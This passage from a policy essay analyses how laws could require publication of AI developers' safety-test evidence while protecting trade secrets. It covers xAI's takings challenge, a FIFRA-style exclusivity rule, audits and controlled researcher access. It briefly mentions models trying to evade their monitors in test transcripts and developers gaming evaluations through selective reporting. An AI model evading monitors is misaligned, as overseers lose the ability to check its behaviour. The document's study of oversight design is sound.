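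xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on November 18. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges appeared skeptical of xAI and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, a newsletter. The trial court has paused its proceedings, and developers must still publish their summaries. Because the appeal is only about temporary relief, even a decision for California might not resolve the takings claim.

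The drug-price ruling may matter more than the argument over AB 2013. In its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), xAI urged the Supreme Court to review the ruling. According to xAI, the Ninth Circuit accepted that an Oregon law might reveal drug companies' trade secrets but rejected their takings claim because they had chosen to work in a "highly regulated" industry. xAI argues that this conflicts with *Monsanto*, but the conflict is not obvious, since the Supreme Court gave a similar reason there for denying compensation for data filed before 1972.

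It is less clear whether the same reasoning covers AI. xAI, founded in 2023, says it had no reason to expect a disclosure law when it developed its methods. Hattingh replies that the industry was too new for any company to assume that regulation would not follow. He thinks xAI's position is stronger for systems it had already released, because it can no longer avoid the duty by staying out of California.

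He also expects California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act to be safer from such challenges, because they deal with catastrophic risks and let developers withhold trade secrets. A legislature that removed the trade secret exception to get more evidence published would lose the second advantage.

### Writing a publication law that can survive a challenge

Musser expects AI companies to bring more of these cases because they rely so heavily on trade secrets. Copyright may not protect a model's weights, since they come from a mathematical process and not a human author, and patents do not cover abstract ideas. He advises legislators not to treat transparency as the answer to every AI problem. They could set numerical performance standards without making a company reveal how it meets them. Such standards would avoid the takings problem but would not let outside researchers check the evidence.

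A legislature that wants publication should not promise secrecy that it may later withdraw. If a developer gave federal testers its full results in 2027 under a statute that guaranteed confidentiality, and Congress decided in 2028 to publish everything in the government's files, the developer would have much the same claim as Monsanto had for the data it filed between 1972 and 1978. Congress could avoid this by publishing only evidence filed after the new law takes effect, or by paying for the older material. A drafter would first need to find out what officials have already promised, which is difficult while the White House's testing framework remains secret. California has a similar problem with the summaries it now exempts from its public records law.

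The statute should also specify which evidence the regulator will publish and when, and, in exchange, what approval the developer can get and how long exclusivity will last. Musser thinks a clear refusal to promise secrecy will at least reduce the risk of a successful takings claim. Exclusivity strengthens the exchange only if it is worth something to the developer. As long as no official approves models, a court could reasonably conclude that the developer has received nothing for its secrets.

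Musser warns legislators to be ready for litigation anyway. He suggests they could defend the publication of safety-testing procedures by citing the states' traditional freedom to regulate property for public health. Governments can also sometimes take property in an emergency without paying. *Philip Morris* shows that courts may not accept a general appeal to health, so the legislature should record which dangers it expects publication to reduce and why a narrower disclosure would not be enough.

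Finally, the statute should provide a forum for compensation claims. Musser considers this perhaps the most important step, because it makes a court less likely to strike down the whole law. He attributes the result in *Philip Morris* to the lack of such a process in Massachusetts. Torruella's explanation was narrower. A court would not normally block a taking when the owner could sue for payment, but the state had failed to raise that objection.

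FIFRA's arbitration process is an incomplete model because it covers payment for a competitor's reliance on the data, but not for losses from publication. Under an exclusivity rule, most of the remaining claims would be for know-how that competitors learned from the published evidence. No later applicant would owe payment for that, so the government would have to pay any valid claim. Congress could require developers with claims under a federal law to go to an arbitrator before suing under the Tucker Act. A state would have to create its own procedure and set aside the money, since the Tucker Act covers only claims against the United States.

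## Drafting an exclusivity rule for AI safety evidence

No one appears to have published a proposal to give AI safety evidence exclusivity. The closest ideas come from medicine. Legal scholars have suggested a period of exclusivity for software that advises doctors, if its makers put it through FDA review. *AI in Pharmaceutical Research and Development* (2026) proposes adjusting the exclusivity periods for drugs according to how much more efficient AI makes their development. Neither idea covers the safety tests of a frontier model, so a drafter has to adapt the older rules for drugs, pesticides and devices.

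The table outlines one possible rule. It assumes that Congress has already created a review that can stop a model's release, because exclusivity would otherwise have nothing to restrict.

| Choice | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Qualifying evidence | Results of privately funded tests that the regulator uses in approving a model |
| Reliance | Counting those results in favor of another company's model |
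| Form and length | Twelve months of exclusivity from approval, then two years of data compensation; compensation from the start for models derived from the originator's open weights |
| Publication | On release day; two weeks earlier for open-weight models; up to six months later for a new method |
| Security | The regulator decides what to withhold, and until when |
| Hazard findings | Anyone may use them at once |
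| False or selective evidence | The originator loses protection for all its evidence on that risk |
| Other countries | One term, starting with the first approval in any participating country |

### Which evidence qualifies

The 1978 subcommittee on trade secrets, whose paper the Council on Environmental Quality circulated, defined health and safety data to include the objectives, methods, results and significance of any test. A duty to publish AI safety evidence could use the same definition, since outsiders can't judge a result without knowing how the developer ran the test. Exclusivity should cover only the results, because if it also covered methods, a rival could not run a good published test on its own model.

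The subcommittee dealt only with data that agencies had the power to demand. Limiting exclusivity to such data would stop developers from submitting cheap extra tests just to block rivals, but would not reward them for testing more than the law requires. A compromise is to protect any result that the regulator cites in its decision, whether or not it demanded the test.

Government testers sometimes evaluate models together with developers, which complicates exclusivity. EPA gives no exclusivity to a pesticide study that the government generated or helped to fund, but the company can still claim compensation for the privately funded share. EPA reasons that a payment can be divided between public and private contributions, while a right to exclude others cannot. The same rule would suit AI. If a developer paid $3 million of a $5 million study, rivals could rely on the study immediately but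 would owe a share of the $3 million.

Evidence should qualify for exclusivity even if it is already public. *Ideation and implementation of an open science drug discovery business model* lists nine markets, including the United States, the EU and Japan, that apply exclusivity to new drugs even when the data are publicly available. Without this rule, a developer could lose protection by publishing its results in a system card, and so would have a reason to publish less.

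The statute also needs a cutoff for older tests. Wong and Zhao report that China's 2025 draft rules gave no exclusivity to drug applications that the regulator had accepted before the rules took effect. A similar cutoff would avoid rewarding AI developers for work they have already done.

### What counts as reliance

The simplest rule would restrict only later applicants that cite the originator's results. It is easy to enforce, but it lets the regulator consult the originator's file on its own initiative when it reviews a later application. FIFRA prevents this by barring EPA from considering exclusive data in support of another company's application without the originator's written permission.

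AI regulators will inevitably learn from the files they read. *Certified Safe* lists the private bank of experiments that a regulator would build up as one of the regulator's advantages over developers. A workable rule would let officials use that bank to ask a later applicant for more evidence, but never to accept less. Suppose developer A's tests show that fine-tuning weakens a common safeguard. The regulator could make developer B test for the same weakness, but could not excuse B from a test because A's model had passed it.

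The rule needs an exception for customers. Under FIFRA, a company that buys a registered ingredient from a registered source generally does not have to support the ingredient with data again if the source's registration covers the intended uses. Likewise, an app maker that pays for access to A's model should be able to rely on A's approval for any use that A tested. A can include the cost of its tests in the price of access.

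The drafter must also decide what happens to an application that arrives before the term ends. *Patent term extension and test data protection obligations* distinguishes a bar on accepting the application from a weaker bar on approving it. A bar on acceptance lasts longer in practice, as it does for new US drugs, because review can't start until the term ends. The American AI Security Act would allow a review of up to 60 days, so a bar on acceptance could stretch a 12-month term to about 14 months. The weaker bar is better for AI, since two extra months can be a long time in this market.

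### Exclusive use or payment

According to *Raising the Barriers to Access to Medicines in the Developing World*, supporters of exclusivity for drugs argue that it encourages innovation, protects companies' property and prevents unfair free-riding. The innovation argument is weaker for AI. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models of 2024 at over $100 million. If the safety tests cost a few million dollars, a developer will rarely decide against training a model because rivals could reuse them. The prospect of reuse may still affect how much the developer spends on tests beyond the minimum.

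The fairness argument supports payment more than a ban. A later applicant that pays its share is no longer free-riding, and the public avoids the delay and expense of repeated tests. Compensation also addresses at least part of the property argument, as it did for Monsanto.

Exclusivity has the practical advantage that nobody has to set a price. FIFRA leaves pricing to arbitrators, and a long arbitration over an AI test could end after customers had moved on to newer models. The proposed rule therefore starts with a short period of exclusivity, then sets the price by formula, dividing the originator's costs into equal shares as Boyd recommended for pesticides. The originator would file its costs with its evidence so later applicants could see the price in advance.

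During the exclusive period, an originator could still sell other companies permission to rely on its results. EPA honors a letter of permission unless both companies agree to withdraw it. An AI rule should also require both companies to agree. Otherwise, the originator could let another company build a business on its evidence and then threaten to revoke permission.

### A term that fits the life of a model

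Frontier models lose their lead quickly. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in July that GPT-4 topped the group's capabilities index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead was 98 days, for OpenAI's o1, and GPT-5 led for 61. Another 17 models reached the top between the end of GPT-4's lead and June 2026, and they stayed there for a median of about seven weeks.

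For these figures, Epoch AI counted any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. It notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. Developers are also releasing models more often. R&D World (2026), a trade publication, cites a tracker's estimate that the median wait between one top lab's frontier models fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 in 2026.

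FIFRA's ten years of exclusive use is about 75 times as long as the median lead, and the five years for a new US drug is about 37 times as long. Either term would in practice be permanent. Twelve months would outlast even GPT-4's lead. A drafter more worried about competition could choose six months, which would outlast every lead since GPT-4's.

The lead is an imperfect guide, because developers keep selling models after a rival overtakes them. For reliance, the more useful measure is how long later applicants will want the evidence. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A company that waited a year to fine-tune an open-weight model would be starting with an old model, so tests of that model probably lose most of their value to later applicants within a year or two.

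Some evidence can remain useful for several generations of models, such as data on how novices perform a laboratory task without AI, or tests of a safeguard that many products share. The two years of compensation are mainly for such evidence. Exclusivity should start when the regulator approves the first model that the evidence supports, and the two years of compensation should start when exclusivity ends. Under FIFRA, a slow review can use up the time for collecting payment, and this timing would prevent that.

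### When to publish and what to withhold

For licensed products, the 1978 subcommittee preferred publication before approval, while the public could still influence the decision. For a frontier model, publishing the evidence early also lets rivals learn what is coming. If the regulator published A's file two weeks before the model's release, rivals would get notice equal to more than a quarter of the median lead.

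Publication on release day avoids this but gives outside researchers no chance to object beforehand. The regulator can partly make up for that by reopening an approval if researchers later find a serious error. This works for a model that A hosts on its own servers, because A can restrict or withdraw it. Nobody can recall weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, so the regulator should publish the evidence for an open-weight model before release. An open-weight developer also has less to lose from early notice, since it is about to release the weights anyway.

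A developer that invents a new test method could keep it secret for up to six months, but would have to give the method to the regulator and publish the results immediately. The short period limits the harm if a developer exaggerates how new its method is. The House of Representatives once considered a much longer period, five years, for "innovative" pesticide methods.

Security is a separate ground for withholding evidence, and the older regimes offer little guidance on it. Developers know their own weaknesses best, which is a reason to let them make the redactions, as California does. But a developer can describe an embarrassing result as a security risk. Under the proposed rule, the developer would mark passages and give its reasons, and the regulator would decide. The passages would stay confidential until then, because officials cannot undo a mistaken release.

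Each redaction should specify the event that will end it. Live test questions would become public when the developer retired the test, and details of a weakness would become public when the developer fixed it. But accurate instructions for making a weapon would stay secret indefinitely. Withheld results would keep their exclusivity, since a developer should not lose protection for following a security rule.

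### Dangerous findings and misleading evidence

The 1978 subcommittee thought data showing a substantial hazard should be free for anyone to use. Suppose A discovers that a classifier used by many developers misses dangerous requests in Swahili. Other developers should be able to act on that finding immediately, and the regulator should be able to ask each of them about it. A rival could cite A's finding to justify a new safeguard, but would need its own tests to prove the safeguard worked.

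One objection is that this penalizes the developers that look hardest for problems, because their most important discoveries get the least protection. Limiting the exception to the finding itself reduces the penalty, because A's other results from the same study would remain protected.

The rule also has to discourage developers from testing badly. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that companies may have an incentive to make their own evaluations too lax, so that their systems are less likely to fail them. Companies may also prefer to design the evaluations themselves so that the design favors them.

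Selective reporting is a simple way to do this. Suppose a dangerous model fails a noisy test 80% of the time. A developer that runs the test five times and submits only the best result has about a 67% chance of showing a pass. To prevent this, the regulator could make developers register each test before running it, much as the EU makes food companies notify EFSA of the studies they commission. An unexplained difference between the register and the file would then be grounds for an investigation.

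A developer that submitted false evidence or hid a result would lose exclusivity and compensation for all its evidence on the risk concerned. The penalty would be the loss of protection for its sound studies, since nobody should rely on the false result anyway. A harsher rule could remove protection for the whole file, but developers might then be afraid to correct honest mistakes. Developers that correct such mistakes promptly should keep their rights.

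Loss of exclusivity will not deter much fraud by itself. A developer that stands to earn $50 million from a release will not give it up to protect a $1 million interest in its test data. The regulator would also need the power to impose fines and withdraw approval.

### Protection in other countries

When a country publishes its developers' safety evidence, those developers may be left unprotected abroad. The country could accept that risk and publish quickly, or it could wait for a treaty, which might take longer than several generations of models. As a middle course, each country could protect foreign evidence, even after it is published, if the other country does the same.

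The exclusivity term should begin with the first approval in any participating country. If a separate 12-month term began with each approval, a developer that won approval in the United States in January 2028 and in Europe in December 2028 could keep a European competitor from relying on its tests until December 2029. With a single term, protection would end everywhere in January 2029.

Wong and Zhao report that China's 2025 draft rules for drugs would have required applicants to prove when a drug first won approval abroad and to take responsibility for the truth of their documents. An AI regulator could require the same proof of the date, along with a signed statement of who produced each test result. The statement would matter most in countries that have no exclusivity of their own but are willing to reject copied evidence.

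### What the originator loses

According to the 1978 subcommittee, test data could keep out competitors that had none, reveal research trends and help a company market its product. A drafter can make a similar division for AI and write the originator's loss from publication as

*L* = *R* + *K* + *S* − *P*

*R* is the reliance loss, the profit the originator loses because other companies use its evidence to win approval sooner or more cheaply. *K* is the loss when rivals copy its methods (know-how leakage). *S* is the strategic loss when they learn about its capabilities and plans. *P* is any payment the originator receives. The baseline is that the evidence stays secret and the regulator does not use it to approve anyone else.

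If the evidence is published and others may rely on it freely, the originator loses *R* + *K* + *S*. Compensation reduces this loss by *P*. Exclusivity removes *R* and leaves a loss of *K* + *S*, minus anything the originator earns by selling permission. Exclusivity therefore removes a share of the loss equal to *R* / (*R* + *K* + *S*).

There are no public figures for most of these amounts. All the numbers in the two cases that follow are illustrative.

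### A company fine-tunes an open-weight model

Company A releases an open-weight model. Company B fine-tunes it for engineers and needs approval for its version. A has spent $4 million testing the model for dangerous knowledge, and the results still apply to B's version. B must spend $1 million testing refusals and anything else that fine-tuning could have changed.

B's product will be competitive for 12 months and earn $1 million for each month it is on sale, before testing costs. If B can rely on A's tests, it needs one month for its own tests and can sell the product for the remaining 11 months. If it has to repeat A's tests, testing takes four months and costs $5 million, which leaves eight months of sales.

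A loses $300,000 in business each month that B is on the market. Reliance brings B to market three months sooner, so *R* is $900,000. A has already given away the model and its tests use familiar methods, so *K* is only $200,000 and *S* $100,000. B saves $500,000 on repeating the tests if it can read how A ran them. Under compensation, B pays half the cost of A's tests, or $2 million.

| Regime | A's gain or loss compared with secrecy | B's profit |
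|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 0 | $3.0 million |
| Publication with exclusivity | −$0.3 million | $3.5 million |
| Publication with compensation | +$0.8 million | $8.0 million |
| Publication with free reliance | −$1.2 million | $10.0 million |

Exclusivity recovers 75% of what A loses when B relies on its tests for free, but B spends $3.5 million repeating tests whose results are already public. B also loses three months of sales, and the average lag between open and closed models is only slightly longer than that. Both companies do better if B compensates A for relying on its tests, so the proposed rule lets companies rely on an open-weight model's tests from the start if they pay.

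A and B might reach a similar result by bargaining under exclusivity. B would earn $10 million with A's permission and $3.5 million without it, so it would pay up to $6.5 million. A would accept anything above $900,000. If they split the difference, the price would be $3.7 million, nearly the full cost of A's tests. But the talks could fail, or take so long that B saves no time.

Compensation is less attractive to A when B is a closer competitor. A $2 million payment covers A's losses only if each month of B's competition costs A less than about $570,000. At $1 million a month, *R* would be $3 million, and A would be $1.3 million worse off than under secrecy. An open-weight developer that expected this could keep its next model closed, so the regulator should watch for a fall in open releases after the rule takes effect.

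### A frontier rival reads the report and cites nothing

Company C trains its own frontier model and runs all its own safety tests. In this case, the regulator publishes A's complete file as soon as A submits it, 60 days before release. C copies a technique that A invented for finding hidden weaknesses. It also notices that A's model is surprisingly good at a certain kind of task and moves engineers to work on that task.

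Suppose the copied technique costs A $8 million in sales, because customers no longer see A's product as safer. The early news of the product's capabilities costs A another $4 million. C gains $7 million from the technique and $3 million from the news. *R* is zero because C's application contains none of A's results.

Under secrecy, neither company gains or loses anything. Under exclusivity, A loses $12 million and C gains $10 million. Exclusivity restores none of A's loss, because the figures are the same under compensation, where C owes nothing for evidence it does not rely on, and under free reliance, where C has no use for the right to rely on it.

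Changing the timing helps A much more. If publication on release day cuts the strategic loss to $1 million, and a six-month delay in publishing the technique cuts the know-how loss to $3 million, A's total loss falls from $12 million to $4 million. However, other developers' users would wait six months for a technique that might protect them.

Because most frontier developers train their own models, the second case is likely to be more common among the largest competitors. The first case better fits the many companies that adapt open-weight models, though only some of them would need approval.

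### Hidden reliance

A later applicant could copy A's results, change them slightly and present them as its own. Drug companies similarly fear that competitors will use their disclosed data without consent. *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* reports that this fear resurfaced when the EU required earlier publication of trial data. The article considers the new rules no cause for alarm, partly because outsiders can get the full trial reports no earlier than before.

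Copying is a greater danger for AI tests than for drug trials, because a developer can produce a convincing table of scores without recruiting patients. Warning signs would include results without computer logs and mistakes that also appear in A's file. Officials can also rely on A's evidence without admitting it. The sign would be a series of later applicants winning approval with fewer tests than A needed, even though none cites A.

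Under FIFRA, an applicant that chooses its studies individually must give EPA a data matrix, a form that lists each requirement and the study that meets it. The public can see a version with some details removed. An AI regulator could require a similar form along with the original logs, and rerun some tests itself. If 20 of an applicant's 100 results were fake and the regulator reran ten at random, it would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one fake.

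The originator should also be able to challenge an approval. Under FIFRA, it has one year to object that an applicant used its study without permission or submitted an invalid study. An AI regulator would have to decide such objections within about a month, because the exclusive period might otherwise end before the originator got an answer.

### Endless renewal

Developers release new models so often that they could renew exclusivity indefinitely. Suppose developer A gets 12 months of protection for a biology test in March 2028. In January 2029, A adds 20 questions, runs the test on its next model and claims protection until January 2030. A year later, it adds 20 more. A growing number of protected studies that differ little from earlier ones would be a sign of this practice.

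FIFRA limits the problem by protecting data for a new use only for the rest of the original ten years. Under the same rule, A's protection for the revised test would still end in March 2029. A new term should require a study of a different risk, or one that answers a question the earlier test could not. The new term should cover only the new study and leave others free to rely on the old results.

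This would sometimes be unfair to a developer that paid for a full new round of testing. Requiring later applicants to compensate the developer if they want the new results can solve that problem without another period of exclusivity.

Pesticide companies can earn three extra years of exclusivity for minor uses, and a 1996 law also allows ten years of exclusive use for data on a new minor use after the original period has expired. EPA can shorten the three-year extension if the company stops selling the product for those uses. Any bonus in an AI rule should have a similar cap and should end if the developer abandons the work that earned it.

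### Costs that keep small companies out

*Certified Safe* warns that smaller companies may be unable to afford an approval process, while companies with more products may get faster decisions and face a lighter burden of proof. It considers this easy to solve, because a high computing threshold would exempt most small developers and subsidies could help the rest. But a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model may be far smaller than the original developer and still need approval, because its product is built on a very large model.

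If a small company earned only $200,000 a month from the product in the first case, it would take in $2.2 million over 11 months. That is less than the $3 million it would owe for its own tests and its share of A's, so it would not enter the market. The regulator would see fewer first-time applicants, or companies withdrawing after learning the price of reliance.

One remedy is to cap a small company's payment at 10% of what it earns from the product before testing costs. The company would then pay $220,000 to A and keep a profit of $980,000. A public fund could pay A the remaining $1.78 million. *Certified Safe* suggests funding subsidies with fees from larger applicants, and notes that such fees provided just over half of the FDA's budget for medical product safety in 2024.

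Small companies also need to know when their debts will end. FIFRA sets no deadline for an originator to respond to an offer of payment, so the originator can make its claim long after the other company has entered the market. An AI originator should have to make its claim within 60 days of the offer.

### Rivals that avoid better methods

If a court read the exclusivity rule broadly, developers might be afraid to use one another's safety methods. Suppose one developer publishes a test that finds 90% of serious weaknesses, while the older test finds 60%. In a model with 50 such weaknesses, another developer that kept using the older test to avoid a legal dispute would miss 20 of them instead of five.

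The sign of this would be that developers kept submitting old tests after someone published a better one, or that originators began demanding payment for methods. Officials would also find it harder to compare models, because each company would have a reason to use its own test.

The statute should therefore say that anyone may run a published test on their own model and submit the results. Once the method is public, the regulator could also make it the standard test for every applicant. A would still have exclusivity for its own results, but these would be worth little to a rival with a different model.

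A developer might then invest less in inventing tests. Congress could offer a separate reward, such as three extra months of exclusivity for a developer whose method becomes a standard. The extra months would be worth most to a developer whose results others wanted to cite. If a developer's rivals all trained their own models, the extra months would be worth almost nothing, and a cash prize would be a better incentive.

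## Comparing exclusivity with other ways to open the evidence

Exclusivity restricts nothing unless AI models need official approval, and even then it does not stop rivals from copying published methods. Legislators can open the evidence in other ways, most of which work without an approval system. These differ in who sees the evidence, which of the developer's losses they prevent, what they cost, and who can detect abuse.

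### Letting officials contest redactions

Hattingh proposes two limits on developers' right to redact trade secrets. The first, a public interest clause, would stop them from withholding what the public needs to know about catastrophic risks. A legislature could add specific rules to this general test, such as always exempting model weights from disclosure and requiring developers to describe testing techniques where readers need them to judge whether the tests were adequate.

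The second is his procedure for challenging redactions. If the attorney general objects to a redaction, the developer can defend it or suggest another way to convey the information. The developer then publishes the revised document. Such alternative disclosures could settle many disputes. Suppose a developer has invented a cheap safety test and redacts the whole method. It might offer to publish what the test measures, how often it misses a problem and what it found, and withhold only the shortcut that makes it cheap. Readers could then judge the test, and rivals would still have to work out the shortcut.

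Hattingh leaves several choices to the legislature, including whether officials must review every redaction and how much the developer has to prove. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' fracking rules already require companies to justify secrecy if officials challenge it. Under the chemical rules, members of the public can also petition for a challenge. An AI law should allow such petitions too, because an outside specialist may notice a suspicious gap that a lawyer in the attorney general's office would miss.

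Contestable redactions do not protect the developer from competitors. When the public interest limit applies, the developer gives up know-how and gets nothing in return. Hattingh still wants the limit in place early, before developers come to expect secrecy, because that expectation could support a takings claim.

Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, oppose exemptions of this kind. They argue that carving areas of public interest out of trade secret law is likely to lead to uncertainty, over-inclusion and ineffectiveness. Hattingh's clause is open to the criticism about uncertainty, since a developer and an attorney general could honestly disagree about what the public needs to know. He accepts some disagreement because nobody can list in advance every detail that will matter for safety. Keller and Aplin would instead secure the public's right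 to know through third-party participation and "public-interest stewardship". This could mean letting selected outsiders examine the secret while it legally remains a secret.

### Giving researchers controlled access

Morten (2023), in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets*, proposes that US agencies create "bounded gardens" of corporate secrets, sharing them only with chosen recipients and on set terms. Agencies can do this when they release information on their own initiative. When someone requests a record under the Freedom of Information Act, by contrast, an agency must either release it to anyone who asks or find a legal ground to withhold it. Competitors want a secret so that they can improve their own products, while researchers and consumer groups usually want to know whether the product is dangerous. An agency can therefore give researchers and consumer groups access without giving it to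 competitors.

He describes three kinds of control. Applicants first explain who they are, what they plan to do and how they will keep the information secure. They then sign an agreement, which can ban commercial use and require them to report dangers promptly or publish their findings. Finally, the agency can let them search the data without downloading them. For example, EPA could tell an environmental group whether a fracking fluid contains a particular chemical, and how much, without revealing the rest of the formula. An AI regulator could let a researcher count how often a model tried to evade its monitors in 50,000 test transcripts, without handing over the transcripts.

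US health agencies already run programs like this. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) shares medical research data through a repository called BioLINCC. Applicants need a credible research plan, commercial users can get only some of the data, and everyone must destroy their copies when they finish. Morten found no reported misuse in the repository's many years of operation. The agency that runs Medicare had approved about 40 institutions to use its claims data by September 2022. The agency can fine institutions that handle patients' information insecurely.

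A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that most of the examples in Morten's article protect privacy rather than corporate interests. This weakens the evidence from BioLINCC, because a frontier developer's rival might pay far more for a new testing method than anyone would pay for old heart-disease data. Health Canada's program is a closer precedent. Under it, Health Canada shares even unredacted trade secrets with people whose projects are noncommercial and concern health or public safety, and asks them how they will tell Canadians what they find.

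Controlled access reduces leaks of know-how but cannot eliminate them. In the earlier example of a frontier rival, publishing a new technique cost its inventor $8 million. Suppose the regulator instead shows the technique to 20 researchers, each with an independent 2% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is about 33%, so the expected loss is $2.7 million. If the researchers can read it only on the regulator's computers, and this cuts each one's chance of leaking it to 0.5%, the expected loss falls to about $760,000.

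Morten thinks a secret shared on these terms would probably remain a trade secret in law, which should also reduce any takings claim. The main burden is staff time, because an agency may need years to write the rules and must then vet applicants and monitor what they do. Morten expects some savings because officials can give trusted users whole files without redacting them line by line. The FDA spent more than $300 million answering Freedom of Information Act requests between 2008 and 2017.

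The statute should authorize the regulator to share AI evidence and require it to do so. Congress has barred some agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, from disclosing trade secrets at all. Others have the power but don't use it. A 1978 rule lets EPA disclose confidential pesticide formulas at public hearings, but according to Morten, the agency has never used the rule to inform the public directly.

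In Europe the debate is partly about whether officials themselves can get the evidence. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticizes the confidentiality article of the EU AI Act and proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. Researchers would still need a separate right of access.

### Hiring independent auditors

Auditors can examine evidence that a developer will not show to the public. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires annual audits of the largest frontier developers. California and New York do not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois requirement applies from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

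The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can require confidentiality, limit note-taking and make the auditor read the material on the developer's premises. Neither company can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result.

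The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe any material departures from the act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, assess the developer's internal controls and explain what the auditor reviewed. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any developer that must be audited, $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue.

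The auditor checks only whether the developer wrote a safety framework, followed it and made the required disclosures. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass without showing that its model is safe.

The Illinois act also gives access to redacted passages and the power to challenge redactions to different parties. The auditor can read the passages but may be bound to keep them confidential, and the attorney general, who can sue the developer, is entitled to see only the redacted report. Hattingh, writing about earlier bills, doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle disputed trade secret claims. An auditor hoping to be rehired next year has another reason to avoid such disputes. Employees who work on critical safety risks may be better placed to expose abuse, because the act protects them from retaliation if they report a violation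 to the attorney general.

California has begun by regulating AI auditors through AB 1405, which became law on September 9, 2026. According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state. An auditor may not take on an audit if it has an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit.

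Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and the summary mentions no duty to publish it, so the bill does little by itself to open the evidence. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* reports that SB 813, from the same session, directs a state agency to set requirements for independent organizations that assess the risks of AI models. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the California legislation was a first step toward future audit requirements.

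### Embedding outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators. An evaluator who is present all year could see tests that a yearly auditor would miss, including those that staff ran and never wrote up. That would make selective reporting harder. In the earlier example, where a developer ran a noisy test five times and submitted only the best result, an embedded evaluator could have seen the other four results.

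A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can limit what they see or end the arrangement, unless a contract prevents this. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff and depend on its goodwill may also hesitate to criticize it. A legislature could reduce both problems by giving evaluators fixed terms and a right to report directly to the regulator, and by requiring them to disclose any request for access that the company refused. The public would still see only what the evaluators were free to publish.

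### Delaying publication and paying for tests

Delaying publication protects information that loses its value quickly, such as news of a model's capabilities. The US patent office does this with patent applications, which it generally keeps confidential for 18 months and then publishes. That would be too long for AI, since it is about eleven times the median lead of the frontier models that followed GPT-4. A delay costs little to administer if the statute sets the publication date in advance, and anyone can notice when a developer misses that date.

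A government can also pay for tests and publish the results. The developer then has no testing investment to recover, so the government has no reason to stop other developers from relying on the results. This works best for evidence that many developers need. In the earlier study of laboratory novices, half of the $4 million cost went to the group that had only the internet. If five developers each paid for such a group, they would spend $10 million in total. The government could pay $2 million once and let all five use the results.

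Public funding can also support controlled access. NIH already requires many researchers who take its grants to submit their data to the BioLINCC repository. But in AI, government testers need the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model, and their published results can reveal its capabilities to rivals.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who sees the evidence | Developer's losses it prevents | Main cost | Who can detect abuse |
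|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity with publication | Everyone | Reliance | Delay or repeated tests for later applicants | The originator and the regulator |
| Contestable redactions | Everyone, except for redactions that survive review | None where the public interest limit applies | Expert staff and legal disputes | Officials, and the public if it can petition |
| Controlled access | Approved researchers | Most know-how leakage | Vetting and secure computers | The regulator, if it keeps access records |
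| Independent audits | Auditors; the public sees a redacted report | Nearly all competitive losses | Audit fees | Auditors and employees |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators | Nearly all competitive losses | Salaries and the company's time | The evaluators, if they can report freely |
| Delayed publication | Everyone, eventually | Strategic losses and some know-how leakage | Slower spread of safety methods | Anyone who knows the publication date |
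| Publicly funded tests | Everyone, if the government publishes | The cost of testing | Public money | Outside researchers |

### Combinations that make sense

As long as no official approves frontier models, a legislature can get more from audits and redactions that can be challenged than from exclusivity. Illinois could combine the two by letting the auditor send doubtful redactions to the attorney general in confidence. The auditor would only have to identify the passages, and officials would decide whether the developer's claim was valid. Researchers could get controlled access to the passages that remained redacted.

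If Congress creates an approval system, the best combination of these options will depend on the type of evidence. Exclusivity or data compensation suits the full results of expensive tests that use familiar methods. A new elicitation method needs controlled access or delayed release, and test questions still in use should stay under controlled access until the developer retires the test.

Controlled access and delay work well together. In the earlier example, delay cut the originator's total loss from $12 million to $4 million, but outsiders had to wait six months to examine the technique. Suppose the regulator let 20 researchers read it on its own computers during those months, each with the same 0.5% chance of leaking it. An early leak would cost the originator another $5 million, so the expected loss would rise by about $480,000, but outside experts could check the technique while the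 model was still new.

Exclusivity makes little sense if the developer may still keep the evidence secret for commercial reasons. Competitors could not rely on the evidence, and the public would not get to see it in return. US drug law has largely allowed this combination of exclusivity and secrecy.

### Whether the public has to trust the people who look

Auditors, embedded evaluators and approved researchers see evidence that the public cannot. Critics can object that this replaces trust in the developer with trust in people chosen by the developer or the government. Unions and environmental groups objected to the pesticide industry's 1981 plan for reading rooms on similar grounds. A regulator that decides who gets access could also keep out its own critics, since the researchers most eager to read a file may be those who think the regulator approved a dangerous model.

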